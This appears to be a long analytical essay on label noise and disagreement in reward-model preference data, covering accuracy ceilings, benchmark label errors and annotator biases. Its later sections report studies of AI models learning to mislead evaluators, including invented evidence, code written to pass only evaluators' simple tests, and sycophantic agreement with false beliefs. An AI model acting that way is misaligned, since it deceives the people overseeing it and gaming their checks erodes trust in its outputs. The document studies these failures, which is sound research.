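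Votes on a public website can also be insincere. Arena flagged 10,000 votes as the work of bots or people trying to manipulate its rankings, and Driss and colleagues mixed them into a reward model's training data. This could make the model worse at predicting genuine votes on expert prompts, especially when the flagged votes made up a large part of the data. A plain agreement rate doesn't separate insincere votes from mistakes or honest differences of taste.

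### What reward models do with contested pairs

If annotators are evenly split between two responses, a reward model that reflected their views would score the two about equally. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this by training several on each dataset and evaluating them on 500 held-out pairs. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta language model.

One of the models learned to predict the score, from 1 to 5, that HelpSteer2's annotators gave each response. Where the annotators agreed on a winner, the model's scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average. Where most annotators called a tie, the gap was 0.86. On contested pairs it was 1.22, slightly closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie, and it rose to 1.34 where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses.

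The standard training method makes it hard for a reward model to distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. Developers often reduce several labels to the majority choice, so a pair that split three to one looks the same in training as a unanimous one. Training on every individual label should help in theory, because the Bradley-Terry scores would then match how the annotators split. In practice, it lowered the MultiPref model's probabilities on agreed pairs and ties alike, and the model still could not distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. The average probability it gave the response it scored higher fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% on ties.

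The researchers measured that last ability with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a method rates a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed pair. When they treated a small gap between the two responses' scores as the sign of a contested pair, their standard reward models reached 0.44 to 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

They then trained a model to predict a mean and a spread for each response's score, so that it could represent a response that some people love and others hate. On MultiPref, its AUROC for predicting disagreement was 0.62, compared with 0.46 for a standard model trained on majority choices. The two models had almost the same pairwise accuracy, 66.4% and 66.3%, so a developer who saw only the accuracies would have no reason to prefer the one that better predicts disagreement. Even the best method in the study, a model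 that predicted the whole distribution of HelpSteer2 scores, predicted disagreement only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.65.

Language models that act as judges have the same weakness. A judge given the instructions from a popular benchmark picked a winner on 73.8% of MultiPref's contested pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues also used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests that uses a language model as judge. On 21 of them, some responses complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred compliance. The judge would therefore mark down a model for following a developer's policy of refusing whenever a reasonable person might object.

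### Reward-model accuracy beside the ceilings

If each test label is one annotator's choice and the agreement rate is a, the accuracy ceiling is between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2 (see the previous section). Each comparison below uses an agreement rate and a reward model accuracy from the same or nearly the same data.

| Test labels | Agreement rate | Range for the ceiling | Reward model's accuracy |
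|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries, OpenAI, 2020 | 66.9% | 67% to 79% | 66.5% |
| InstructGPT labellers whose choices were in the training data | 72.6% | 73% to 84% | 72.4% |
| InstructGPT labellers whose choices were not | 72.6% | 73% to 84% | 69.6% |
| Quan's roleplay conversations, 2024 | 74%, over all conversations | 74% to 85% | 68% |

The two OpenAI models at the top of the table agreed with an annotator almost exactly as often as a second annotator would have. The models' accuracy may have been close to the limit or 11 to 13 points below it, depending on how ambiguity was spread over the pairs. The truth is probably in between, so both models probably had some room to improve.

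To get the two accuracies for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. Accuracy was 72.4% for the labellers whose choices were used in training and 69.6% for the group left out, so about three points of the accuracy came from fitting particular people. The 69.6% can't be compared with the 77.3% agreement rate among labellers who produced no training data, because those labellers were not the people in the left-out groups. The gap of nearly eight points therefore doesn't show how far the model lagged behind people.

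Quan's result shows that a low score can come from the model rather than the annotators. After ordinary training, a 1.8-billion-parameter reward model levelled off at 56% accuracy on roleplay conversations. Quan then trained separate parts of it to judge six aspects, such as empathy and consistency of personality, using labels from another language model, and trained a small network to combine them. Accuracy on the same test set peaked at 68%. The annotators' disagreement had not changed, so at least 12 of the original 44 points of error were avoidable, minus a small allowance because 68% was the best score at any point in training. The ceiling may also be higher than the table suggests, because the annotators settled their differences by discussion, and an agreed ranking can be easier to predict than one person's choice.

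Quan also wrongly concludes that if annotators agree 60% to 75% of the time, at least 25% of the labels are noise. At 75% agreement, the error floor is at least about 15% and at most 25%. If each pair has one right answer and each annotator independently misses it 15% of the time, two annotators disagree on roughly a quarter of the pairs, because either of them may be wrong.

In MultiPref, at least one of the four annotators dissents on each contested pair (39% of pairs), so no prediction can match more than three quarters of the labels there. A predictor that reached this limit and matched every label on the other 61% of pairs would score 0.61 + 0.39 × 0.75, or about 90%. The best reward model matched 66.4% of the labels, so the highest possible accuracy is somewhere between about 66% and 90%. That range is too wide to tell how good the model is.

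### What 63% agreement implies for HH-RLHF

For HH-RLHF's 63%, the formula gives a ceiling between 63% and about 75.5%. Taken at face value, this range means that a reward model that matches 72% of the labels would be close to the limit, and that no model could match 80% without a leak of test data.

But the 63% compares researchers with crowdworkers, and only crowdworkers produced the labels. A model that imitated the researchers would match 63% of the labels, so the ceiling is at least that high. The upper end of 75.5% holds only if both groups judge responses in the same way, which is doubtful because Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers probably differed in how much they knew and how closely they read. If the crowdworkers were unanimous on every pair and the researchers disagreed with them on 37% of pairs, the agreement rate would still be 63%, but a model could match the crowdworkers'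 labels 100% of the time. A score of 80% on HH-RLHF would therefore be worth checking, but it would not prove that anything was wrong.

When a developer trains a model on one group's preferences and tests it on another's, a poor result is also weak evidence of how often people in the second group disagree with each other. Driss and colleagues trained a small reward model on the Arena votes and tested it on science, mathematics and coding pairs labelled by qualified annotators or by checks of correctness. Its average penalty was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 from always giving each response a 50% chance. When they gave more weight to the Arena votes that helped most on a separate sample of such pairs, the penalty fell to 0.557. The votes therefore contained useful information about correctness, but the model that fitted all of them equally had learned mostly other things.

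### Are 39% of HH-RLHF's labels wrong?

A paper from May 2026 offers a more alarming figure. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimate the share of noisy labels in five public datasets:

| Dataset | Samples | Flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
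| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues calculated the 38.97% by running Cleanlab, a software package for confident learning, and dividing the number of samples it flagged by the total. In the flagged samples, the recorded label conflicts with a classifier's prediction. Some of these conflicts are label errors, some are close calls, and some are the classifier's mistakes. The estimate involves no second annotator, so its similarity to the 37% of HH-RLHF pairs on which researchers and crowdworkers disagreed is probably a coincidence.

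Another problem is that the paper's reward models score one response at a time. HH-RLHF's training set has 160,800 pairs, and the 321,600 samples are exactly twice that number, which suggests that each response became a separate item with the label "chosen" or "rejected". But those labels come from comparing the two responses in a pair. A good response is labeled "rejected" if the other one was better, and a classifier can't determine that from one response alone.

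This alone can produce a high estimate. Suppose the quality of responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a developer pairs them at random, and annotators always choose the better one, so no label is wrong. A response of quality 0.7 is better than 70% of the others, so the best classifier gives it a 70% chance of being "chosen". Confident learning uses the average of these probabilities among the chosen responses, which is two thirds, as its threshold. Five ninths of the chosen responses reach it. But one ninth have a quality below one third and were chosen only because the other response was even worse, so they count as confidently "rejected". Scaling up these counts gives an estimate that one in six chosen responses has the wrong label. The same happens with the rejected responses, so the estimated noise ratio for the whole dataset is 17%.

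A weaker classifier raises the noise estimate. If its probabilities are unrelated to the labels, half the chosen responses look "rejected" and half the rejected ones look "chosen", so the estimate is about 50% however good the labels are. The estimate for SHP, which takes its preferences from votes on Reddit comments, is 47.77%, as one would expect if the classifier could predict almost nothing about which comments are preferred.

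The pattern across the five datasets fits this explanation. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback contain a separate rating for each response, and the paper's experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF use a rating of harm severity. A classifier that sees one response can predict such ratings. The other two datasets, which have very high estimates, record comparisons or votes.

A low estimate of label errors doesn't prove that annotators agree. Cleanlab flagged under 4% of HelpSteer, but annotators disagreed on 24% of the pairs in its successor, HelpSteer2, strongly enough to make them contested. HH-RLHF and SHP surely contain many wrong or debatable labels, but we can't tell how many from these figures without a human review.

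Pan and colleagues' training method uses the noise ratio to decide how much of the data to ignore. They tested it on the three datasets with low noise estimates, after adding artificial errors. If a developer used it the same way on HH-RLHF, it would discard 39% of the samples, including many good responses that had lost to better ones.

### Benchmarks with a built-in right answer

The highest achievable accuracy can be close to 100% on a benchmark whose builders choose pairs with a clear winner and label them correctly. In much of RewardBench, one response has a demonstrable fault, such as a bug in a program or a wrong step in a solution, so the label does not depend on anyone's taste.

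*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) checked for label errors in RewardBench. The researchers trained reward models from 40 language models and scored them on the benchmark's 2,985 pairs. They then sampled 50 pairs from those that their ten best models most often got wrong, a sensible place to look for bad labels. Three annotators, all senior doctoral students in language technology, judged each pair. Their majority choice matched the recorded label for 49 of the 50 pairs.

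The check covered only 50 pairs, so the true error rate among the often-missed items could be as high as 11%. The paper also doesn't state whether the annotators knew the recorded label, which would have made them more likely to agree with it. Even so, the check is good evidence that wrong labels were not the main reason the models failed. If the often-missed items make up an eighth of the benchmark, as the best model's score of 88.1% suggests, even an 11% error rate among them would affect little more than 1% of all pairs. The check could not find wrong labels that the models matched.

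Land and Bikel's 2026 audit does not necessarily contradict this result, because most of the items it flagged came from RM-Bench. The other six benchmarks had 278 flagged items in total. Even if all of those had been in RewardBench, they would have made up about 9% of its pairs.

The two studies also selected items differently. The models that Ahrabian and colleagues trained had at most about 10 billion parameters. Such models get many items wrong simply because the items are hard, so a sample of their failures includes many correctly labeled items. Land and Bikel's comparison of stronger and weaker models is a more specific test for wrong labels. The 98% figure is reassuring about RewardBench, but it does not apply to other benchmarks built from similar material, and it cannot rule out a few dozen wrong labels in RewardBench itself.

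Benchmarks like RewardBench barely measure how a reward model behaves on contested pairs, so a model can score highly without being tested on them much. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues reported in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scored 94.1% on RewardBench in 2024. Zhang and colleagues found that on MultiPref the same model matched 63.8% of the annotators' labels and had an AUROC of 0.40 for recognising contested pairs.

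Part of the 30-point gap would remain for any model, because MultiPref's annotators disagree with each other, which lowers the highest accuracy a model can reach. The model had also learned from HelpSteer2's annotators, who may have had different tastes. The gap therefore does not mean that the model was bad at predicting people's preferences. The two scores do show that a model can be very good at spotting a bug or a false step and still give a confident verdict on a question people disagree on.

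Responses without obvious faults differ mainly in length, format, tone and interpretation of the request, which are the most common causes of disagreement in the study by Zhang and colleagues. When a reward model compares such responses, its scores determine whose preferences the finished system follows. A benchmark of clear-cut pairs does not show whose preferences those are.

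## What if a model learns the same mistakes that the test labels contain?

If annotators make the same kind of mistake throughout a dataset, a model can learn it from the training labels and then match the wrong labels in the test set. A worse model can therefore get the highest score. Independent label errors lower the scores of good models, but the best model still has the highest expected score.

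### A shared error on 5% of the items

Suppose annotators favour answers that cite a study, even when the study doesn't exist, and this leads them to the wrong choice on 5% of preference pairs. Every other label is right. The developer splits the pairs at random, so about 5% of the labels in both the training set and the test set are wrong. A model that always picks the better answer then scores about 95% on the test set, while a model that has learned the annotators' habit scores 100%.

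In general, if a shared and learnable error affects a share s of the items, a model that copies it can score 100%, while one that behaves as intended scores at most 1 − s. With s at 5%, the copying model has room for other mistakes as well:

| Model | Measured accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves as intended | 95% | 100% |
| Copies the error, otherwise perfect | 100% | 95% |
| Copies the error and fails on another 4% of pairs | 96% | 91% |

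A developer who picks the highest score would choose either of the copying models over the one that is always right.

A larger test set makes the wrong choice more certain. The first two models disagree on 50 of 1,000 pairs, or 5,000 of 100,000, and the copying model is marked correct on all of them. The theorem that a perfect classifier has the highest expected score doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the chance of a mislabelling depends only on the item's true class. In this case, the chance depends on whether a response contains an invented citation.

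The annotators don't all have to make the mistake. Let w be the share of annotators who choose wrongly on the affected pairs, and suppose each label is one annotator's choice. The copying model's expected lead is then

lead = s(2w − 1)

If 60% of annotators fall for the invented study, the copying model scores 98% and the intended one 97%. If only 40% do, the copying model scores 97% and the intended one 98%. A mistake that most annotators avoid therefore still lowers the intended model's score, but copying the mistake lowers a model's score more. Majority voting, a common remedy for noisy labels, makes the problem worse when most annotators are wrong. If three annotators label each pair and each has a 60% chance of falling for the study, the majority is wrong on about 65% of the affected pairs, and the copying model's lead grows from 1 point to 1.5.

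### Rank reversals on mislabelled images

Northcutt and colleagues looked for this effect in 34 image classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet and published through the software libraries PyTorch and Keras. Correcting the validation labels left the overall order of the models almost unchanged. The order changed considerably when the researchers scored the models only on the 1,428 images for which crowdworkers had agreed on a replacement label. NASNet-Large fell from 1st place to 29th, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last place to 1st.

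| Model | Matches the original, wrong label | Rank | Matches the corrected label | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-Large | 19.6% | 1 | 66.3% | 29 |
| Xception | 17.6% | 2 | 68.3% | 24 |
| ResNet-50, Keras version | 14.8% | 9 | 66.8% | 28 |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch version | 13.5% | 20 | 73.7% | 2 |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 31 | 59.0% | 34 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 34 | 82.4% | 1 |

These images make up only 2.9% of those with a settled label. NASNet-Large trails ResNet-18 by 16 points on them, which lowers its accuracy over the whole set by about half a point, too little to change its overall rank.

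None of the models had trained on these images, so NASNet-Large had not memorised their labels. Northcutt and colleagues suggest two reasons why it matches more of the wrong ones. A large network may be better at learning subtle patterns in the training labels, including the annotators' habitual mistakes. Researchers have also spent years choosing network designs by their scores on the original labels, so newer designs may suit the quirks of those labels. Northcutt and colleagues tested neither explanation, and they leave open whether some models are more sensitive to the mismatch between corrected test labels and uncorrected training labels.

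The full results fit the first explanation only loosely. Two SqueezeNets, which are very small networks, stayed in 32nd and 33rd place after the correction, and AlexNet, another early network, came last. The PyTorch and Keras versions of ResNet-50 have the same design and size, yet one ranks 2nd on the corrected labels and the other 28th. Much of that difference must come from something other than size, perhaps the details of training or how the software prepares the images.

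The way the images were chosen may also have helped some networks. A ResNet-50 had flagged the suspicious labels, and every replacement label was a class it had proposed. Similar networks would tend to predict the same classes, and two of the top three on the corrected labels are ResNets. The repeat on CIFAR-10 used only 18 images, too few to settle the question. VGG-11 matched 12 of the corrected labels there, and the larger VGG-19 matched 7.

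Northcutt and colleagues also calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 overall if the share of mislabelled images rose from 2.9% to 9%. The 9% figure looks too low. ResNet-18 leads the PyTorch version of ResNet-50 by 8.7 points on the relabelled images, so the two would tie at 9% only if ResNet-50 led by about 0.9 points on all the other images. ResNet-50 is usually several points more accurate. If it led by five points on those other images, ResNet-18 would overtake it at about 37%.

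The rank reversals are therefore good evidence that models that score higher on wrong labels can score lower on the correct ones, but weak evidence that large models are especially prone to copying label errors. The word-sense audit is a cleaner comparison, and in it the specialised systems trained on human sense labels matched far more of the wrong labels than the general language models did.

### A reward model that agrees with wrong labels

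Land and Bikel found a more extreme case among reward models. They flagged items whose recorded answers stronger models tended to reject, then checked how often each of six reward models agreed with those answers. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which ranks high on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, agreed 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Most of the flagged preference items are pairs, so a model that guessed would agree a little under half the time. The Skywork model therefore accepted the wrong labels more often than chance would predict, and its peers did so less often.

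Land and Bikel offer two explanations. The Skywork model's developers trained it on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, and some benchmark items may have been included by accident. Alternatively, the developers may have fitted the model too closely to public benchmarks without training on their items, for example by generating similar training pairs or by keeping whichever version scored highest. Either would raise the model's score without making it better at judging responses. If the 40-point difference held on all 842 flagged preference items, it would add about 2.3 points to the model's accuracy across the four preference benchmarks, enough to matter on a leaderboard where many models have similar scores.

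Neither explanation has been confirmed, because Skywork has not released the training data. Land and Bikel call the result a screening signal and note that a model may share a benchmark's labelling rule for other reasons. For example, RM-Bench's wrong labels often favour short responses over formatted ones, so a reward model that had learned to score formatted responses lower might match many of them without having been trained on the benchmark. New pairs built by the same rule would help to separate these possibilities, because a model that had learned the rule would still agree with the wrong labels, while one that had memorised the old items would do no better than other models on the new pairs.

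### Length and confidence

People who judge AI responses share some mistakes, and these are the errors a reward model can learn most easily. The main experiments, from 2023 and 2024, tested models that are now obsolete, so they are better evidence about the kinds of mistakes evaluators make than about how often current models exploit them.

In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, a confident tone hid factual errors from crowdworkers. The table gives the share of responses in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found a factual error:

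| Requested tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones by error rate in the opposite order from the researchers. The researchers checked only about 60 responses for each tone, so their rates are rough, but sampling error can't explain the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up, which suggests that a confident tone made them less likely to do so or less likely to doubt what they read.

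Responses that sounded more assertive also got higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Part of this may be justified, since confidence can be appropriate when an answer is good. Ratings also rose with length until responses became repetitive, which may be partly justified too, since longer answers may contain more useful information. A preference for length becomes a label error only when the shorter response is better. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* (2024) reports that reward models often give too much weight to length and agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness. It attributes this largely to annotators who cannot reliably judge what they read.

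### Agreement with the user

Researchers call a model sycophantic if it seeks a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a false belief. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* whether human preferences encourage this. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which was closer to the user's views. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the annotators' choices on 71.3% of held-out pairs. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

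In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared responses that agreed with them to responses that corrected them. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing response higher than a plain correction 95% of the time. That figure exaggerates the problem, because the plain correction gave no details, while the agreeing response was the one a similar reward model rated most persuasive out of 4,096 attempts. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. Flattery cannot explain their mistakes, because they didn't hold the false beliefs. They had to judge which of two well-written arguments was true without looking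 anything up.

The researchers then used the reward model to choose among 4,096 responses from a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen responses were sycophantic. A judge that always ranked truthful responses higher would have reduced this to about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a false response above an available truthful one. Even so, choosing by the reward model's score reduced sycophancy.

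More recent evidence suggests that annotators have no general preference for agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate how far each response agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. It covered HH-RLHF, Arena, and Community Alignment, a newer dataset with annotators from five countries. Each gap in the table is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

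| Dataset | Equally agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 39.6% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Arena | 51.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 69.8% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement is much stronger when the user is right than when the user makes an invalid moral claim, so most of that preference may not be an error. Arena users, however, favoured responses that supported invalid moral claims by a wide margin, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured responses that challenged them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute this difference partly to who the annotators were and what instructions they had. Arena users pick whichever answer they like, whereas Community Alignment's builders designed it to study differing values.

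The language model used for the ratings matched human judges on about 92% of items in a validation test, so a gap of two or three points could come from its mistakes. The gaps also don't separate agreement from other qualities, such as length or helpfulness. But the comparison weakens the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter people.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a model could also learn a mistake from correct labels. If most users' claims in a dataset are valid, annotators will correctly prefer agreement most of the time. A reward model may then learn to favor agreement even when the user's claim is false. A held-out test with the same mix of claims would contain few false claims that could reveal this mistake.

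### Wrong answers that look right

The experiments on confidence and agreement measure what evaluators prefer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when a developer trains a model on such preferences. The study used two small language models with 7 billion parameters each. One chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Researchers can check the answers to both tasks without relying on the evaluators.

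For the question task, Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the model, one using a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other using one based on Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to do this for programming, so they imitated how the evaluators checked programs. In a pilot study, the evaluators had typically tried two or three simple tests on each program, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests available.

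People then judged output from the models before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had 3 minutes for each question and 10 minutes for each program, and they could run their own tests on the programs. The last two columns show how often they accepted a wrong answer on items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
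|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, human judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed, so the higher approval mostly reflected mistaken judgements. When answering questions, the model learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. When programming, it wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests, which it had never seen. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the original benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's program, but only the trained model's program passed every test that its evaluator tried.

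After training, the evaluators accepted well over half of the wrong answers to questions. If a developer used their verdicts as labels, most of the labels on these answers would be wrong. A judge that repeated the evaluators' mistake and accepted every one of these answers would therefore match more labels than a judge that correctly rejected them.

Wen and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Evaluators spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and wrote more tests, so carelessness wasn't the cause. When the researchers trained a model on real correctness instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often. The largest remaining doubt is whether the evaluators had enough time. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, too long for anyone to read properly in three minutes. The evaluators would probably have caught many more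 errors with an hour per question, but developers seldom pay for that much time.

### Intended behaviour and approved behaviour

These experiments bear on Ajeya Cotra's 2021 argument, noted by Sharma and colleagues, that training AI systems by human approval may produce outputs that appeal to evaluators but are flawed. A model might follow the rule of doing what the developer intends or the rule of doing what evaluators will approve. Both rules lead to the same behaviour and score when the evaluators are right, but the second earns a higher score when they are wrong. Training and model selection depend only on the labels, so they sometimes favour the second rule and never the first.

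A model that learns to predict what evaluators will approve is also more dangerous than one that copies a particular mistake, because it will exploit the mistakes evaluators make on new kinds of tasks. A model that has learned only to favour citations will fail just on responses with invented citations. Suppose evaluators are wrong on 5% of the training items, and the developer later gives the model harder work on which they are wrong 30% of the time. The evaluators still approve all of the model's work, because it fails only where they can't tell, but the share that is right falls from 95% to 70%.

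During training, a reward model or another language model usually stands in for the evaluators, and its instructions can introduce further errors. In a 2026 experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using a language model as the judge. They searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make the judge reward agreement. When the judge's instructions emphasised these values, the trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played them down. When the values were chosen at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. This shows that a judge's bias can pass into a model, but the effect was small even with values selected to produce it.

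### Would a model learn the evaluators' mistakes?

Predicting the evaluators' approval scores higher than following the intended rule, but a model may not learn to do it. It would have to represent the evaluators' mistakes as well as the task, so the intended rule may be simpler. The mistakes may also be too irregular to learn.

We can make this reply more precise by counting the bits needed to describe the labels. Suppose a training set has 100,000 pairs, of which 5,000 have wrong labels. The intended rule and a list of the 5,000 exceptions together describe all the labels. Specifying which pairs are exceptions takes about 28,600 bits, or 3.6 kilobytes. If a short rule such as "annotators favour citations" predicts the exceptions, it can replace the list. If the exceptions are irregular, no shorter description exists. A model can still memorise them, but this won't help on the test set,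 where the exceptions are different.

The saving grows with the amount of data, because the list gets longer while the short rule stays the same length. At a million pairs, the list takes about 286,000 bits. Larger datasets therefore increase the advantage of learning regular mistakes, but not irregular ones. Neural networks don't literally choose the shortest description, so these numbers are only a guide to which errors models are likely to learn from the labels.

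The ImageNet results seem to support the reply, but they may greatly understate how often classifiers copy wrong labels. Every one of the 34 classifiers matched the corrected label far more often than the wrong one, and even NASNet-Large copied fewer than a fifth of the wrong labels. However, these images came from a search for labels that conflicted with a classifier's predictions, which would rarely have found mistakes that classifiers had learned thoroughly. The 38% agreement among the Skywork model's peers has the same limitation, since Land and Bikel looked for labels that conflicted with strong models' predictions.

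Some evaluator mistakes are also more regular than others. Length and a confident tone are easy to detect, so a reward model could learn to favour either from fairly few examples. The preference for agreement on invalid claims varied between datasets, and a rule learned from Arena would score worse on Community Alignment. Mixing data from several groups of evaluators may therefore make some biases harder to learn, but it won't remove a bias that all the groups share.

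The intended rule is also not always simpler than the rewarded one. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the intended rule was to write a program that works on every input, and the rewarded rule was to write one that passes two easy tests. The rewarded rule is less demanding, since any program that works on every input also passes those tests. On difficult tasks, where evaluators can check only a few simple signs of quality, producing those signs may be easier than doing the work.

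## What misbehaviour can go unseen when the labels are noisy?

A model's fault can go unnoticed even when annotators don't share it and no model could learn their mistakes. Independent label errors cause many mismatches between a model's outputs and the test labels, and the few that a rare fault adds are easy to miss. Random errors in the training labels are also hard to detect from a reward model's pairwise accuracy, which can fall by only one point while the model's choice changes on a tenth of the pairs.

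### A fault on one item in 200

Suppose a model behaves as intended on all but 0.5% of the items in a two-class test, and 5% of the labels are independently wrong. On average, a test of 2,000 items would divide like this:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaves as intended | 1,890.5 matches | 99.5 mismatches |
| Model misbehaves | 9.5 mismatches | 0.5 matches |

The model's expected score is 94.55%, compared with 95% for a model without the fault. The standard error of a score on 2,000 items is about 0.49 points, so chance often moves a score by more than this 0.45-point difference. A developer would need about 19,000 items to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

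A larger test helps only if the developer knows the label error rate to within a fraction of a percentage point. A perfect model would also score 94.55% if 5.45% of the labels were wrong instead of 5%, and estimates of the error rate for well-known test sets differ by much more than this 0.45-point difference. If every label were right, 2,000 items would be enough, because the faulty model would have about ten mismatches and a perfect model would have none.

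Reading the mismatches is slow, because the model is at fault in only about one in eleven of them. Someone who reads ten at random has a 40% chance of finding only wrong labels, and could easily conclude that the model is fine. When the label and the model are wrong in the same way, there is no mismatch to read. This hides one fault in 20 if the annotators' errors are independent of the model's, but it can hide all of them if annotators make the same mistake as the model.

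The fault is easier to find if the developer has an earlier version without the fault that otherwise gives the same answers. The two versions would differ on ten items, and the labels would favour the earlier version on nine or ten of them. In practice, versions usually differ on many more items for unrelated reasons, which makes the fault hard to find.

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but whether a 0.5% fault matters depends on the mistake. Choosing the wordier of two good answers 0.5% of the time is harmless, but a chatbot that gives dangerous advice at that rate does so 5,000 times in a million conversations.

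### Annotators who overlook a swapped choice

Psychologists call it choice blindness when people fail to notice that someone has replaced what they chose. In experiments published in 2005, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people also miss swaps when they compare AI responses.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. Each compared 20 pairs of short responses from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. After ten of the pairs, Wu asked participants to explain their choice on a new screen. Six of these screens showed the response they had chosen, and four showed the one they had rejected, under a heading that described it as their choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unchallenged.

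One pair of responses answered the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose the one about the planet Venus and its association with the devil. The next screen showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer is itself a planet. The participant praised this response as specific and accurate.

The 91% figure overstates how easily people changed their minds. In 69 of the 200 cases, the reason fitted the response the participant had originally chosen, so they probably remembered that choice and didn't read the new screen closely. Another 71 reasons were too vague to fit either response. Only 42, or 21%, clearly fitted the swapped response. Language models did most of this sorting, and Wu checked the results by hand.

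The study suggests that asking annotators to explain their choices would catch few wrong clicks. It does not show that 91% of preference labels are unreliable, because nobody swaps responses in ordinary annotation. Wu acknowledges that professional annotation software often keeps both responses on screen, which should make a mistake easier to notice.

The participants' choices matched the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with about 63% for Anthropic's researchers and the 50% expected from guessing. Wu takes this as a sign that many labels are unstable, but the figure measures agreement between two groups of people, on pairs Wu had selected partly for their length. Measuring instability would require showing the same people the same pairs twice.

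### Training on flipped labels

Wu also trained reward models on HH-RLHF's training pairs after flipping a random share of the labels, so that the rejected response counted as the preferred one. One model was DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters, and the other was Gemma-2-2B, with 2 billion. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels. The smaller model's accuracy fell as follows:

| Training labels flipped | Fall in accuracy | Share of the lead over guessing lost |
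|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 5% |
| 20% | 2.5 points | 14% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 26% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | all of it |

The last column accounts for the fact that the model started only about 17 points above guessing. Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged until the corruption is severe. That is fair at 10% corruption, but at 30% the model had lost a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

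Errors in the test labels make these falls look smaller than they are. If Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers were wrong equally often and independently, 63% agreement would mean that about 25% of the HH-RLHF labels are wrong. (Wu's estimate of 10% to 15% would require the researchers to be wrong about a third of the time.) If 25% of the labels are wrong, the measured accuracy gap between two models is half the true gap, so the 4.5-point fall would be a true fall of about 9 points.

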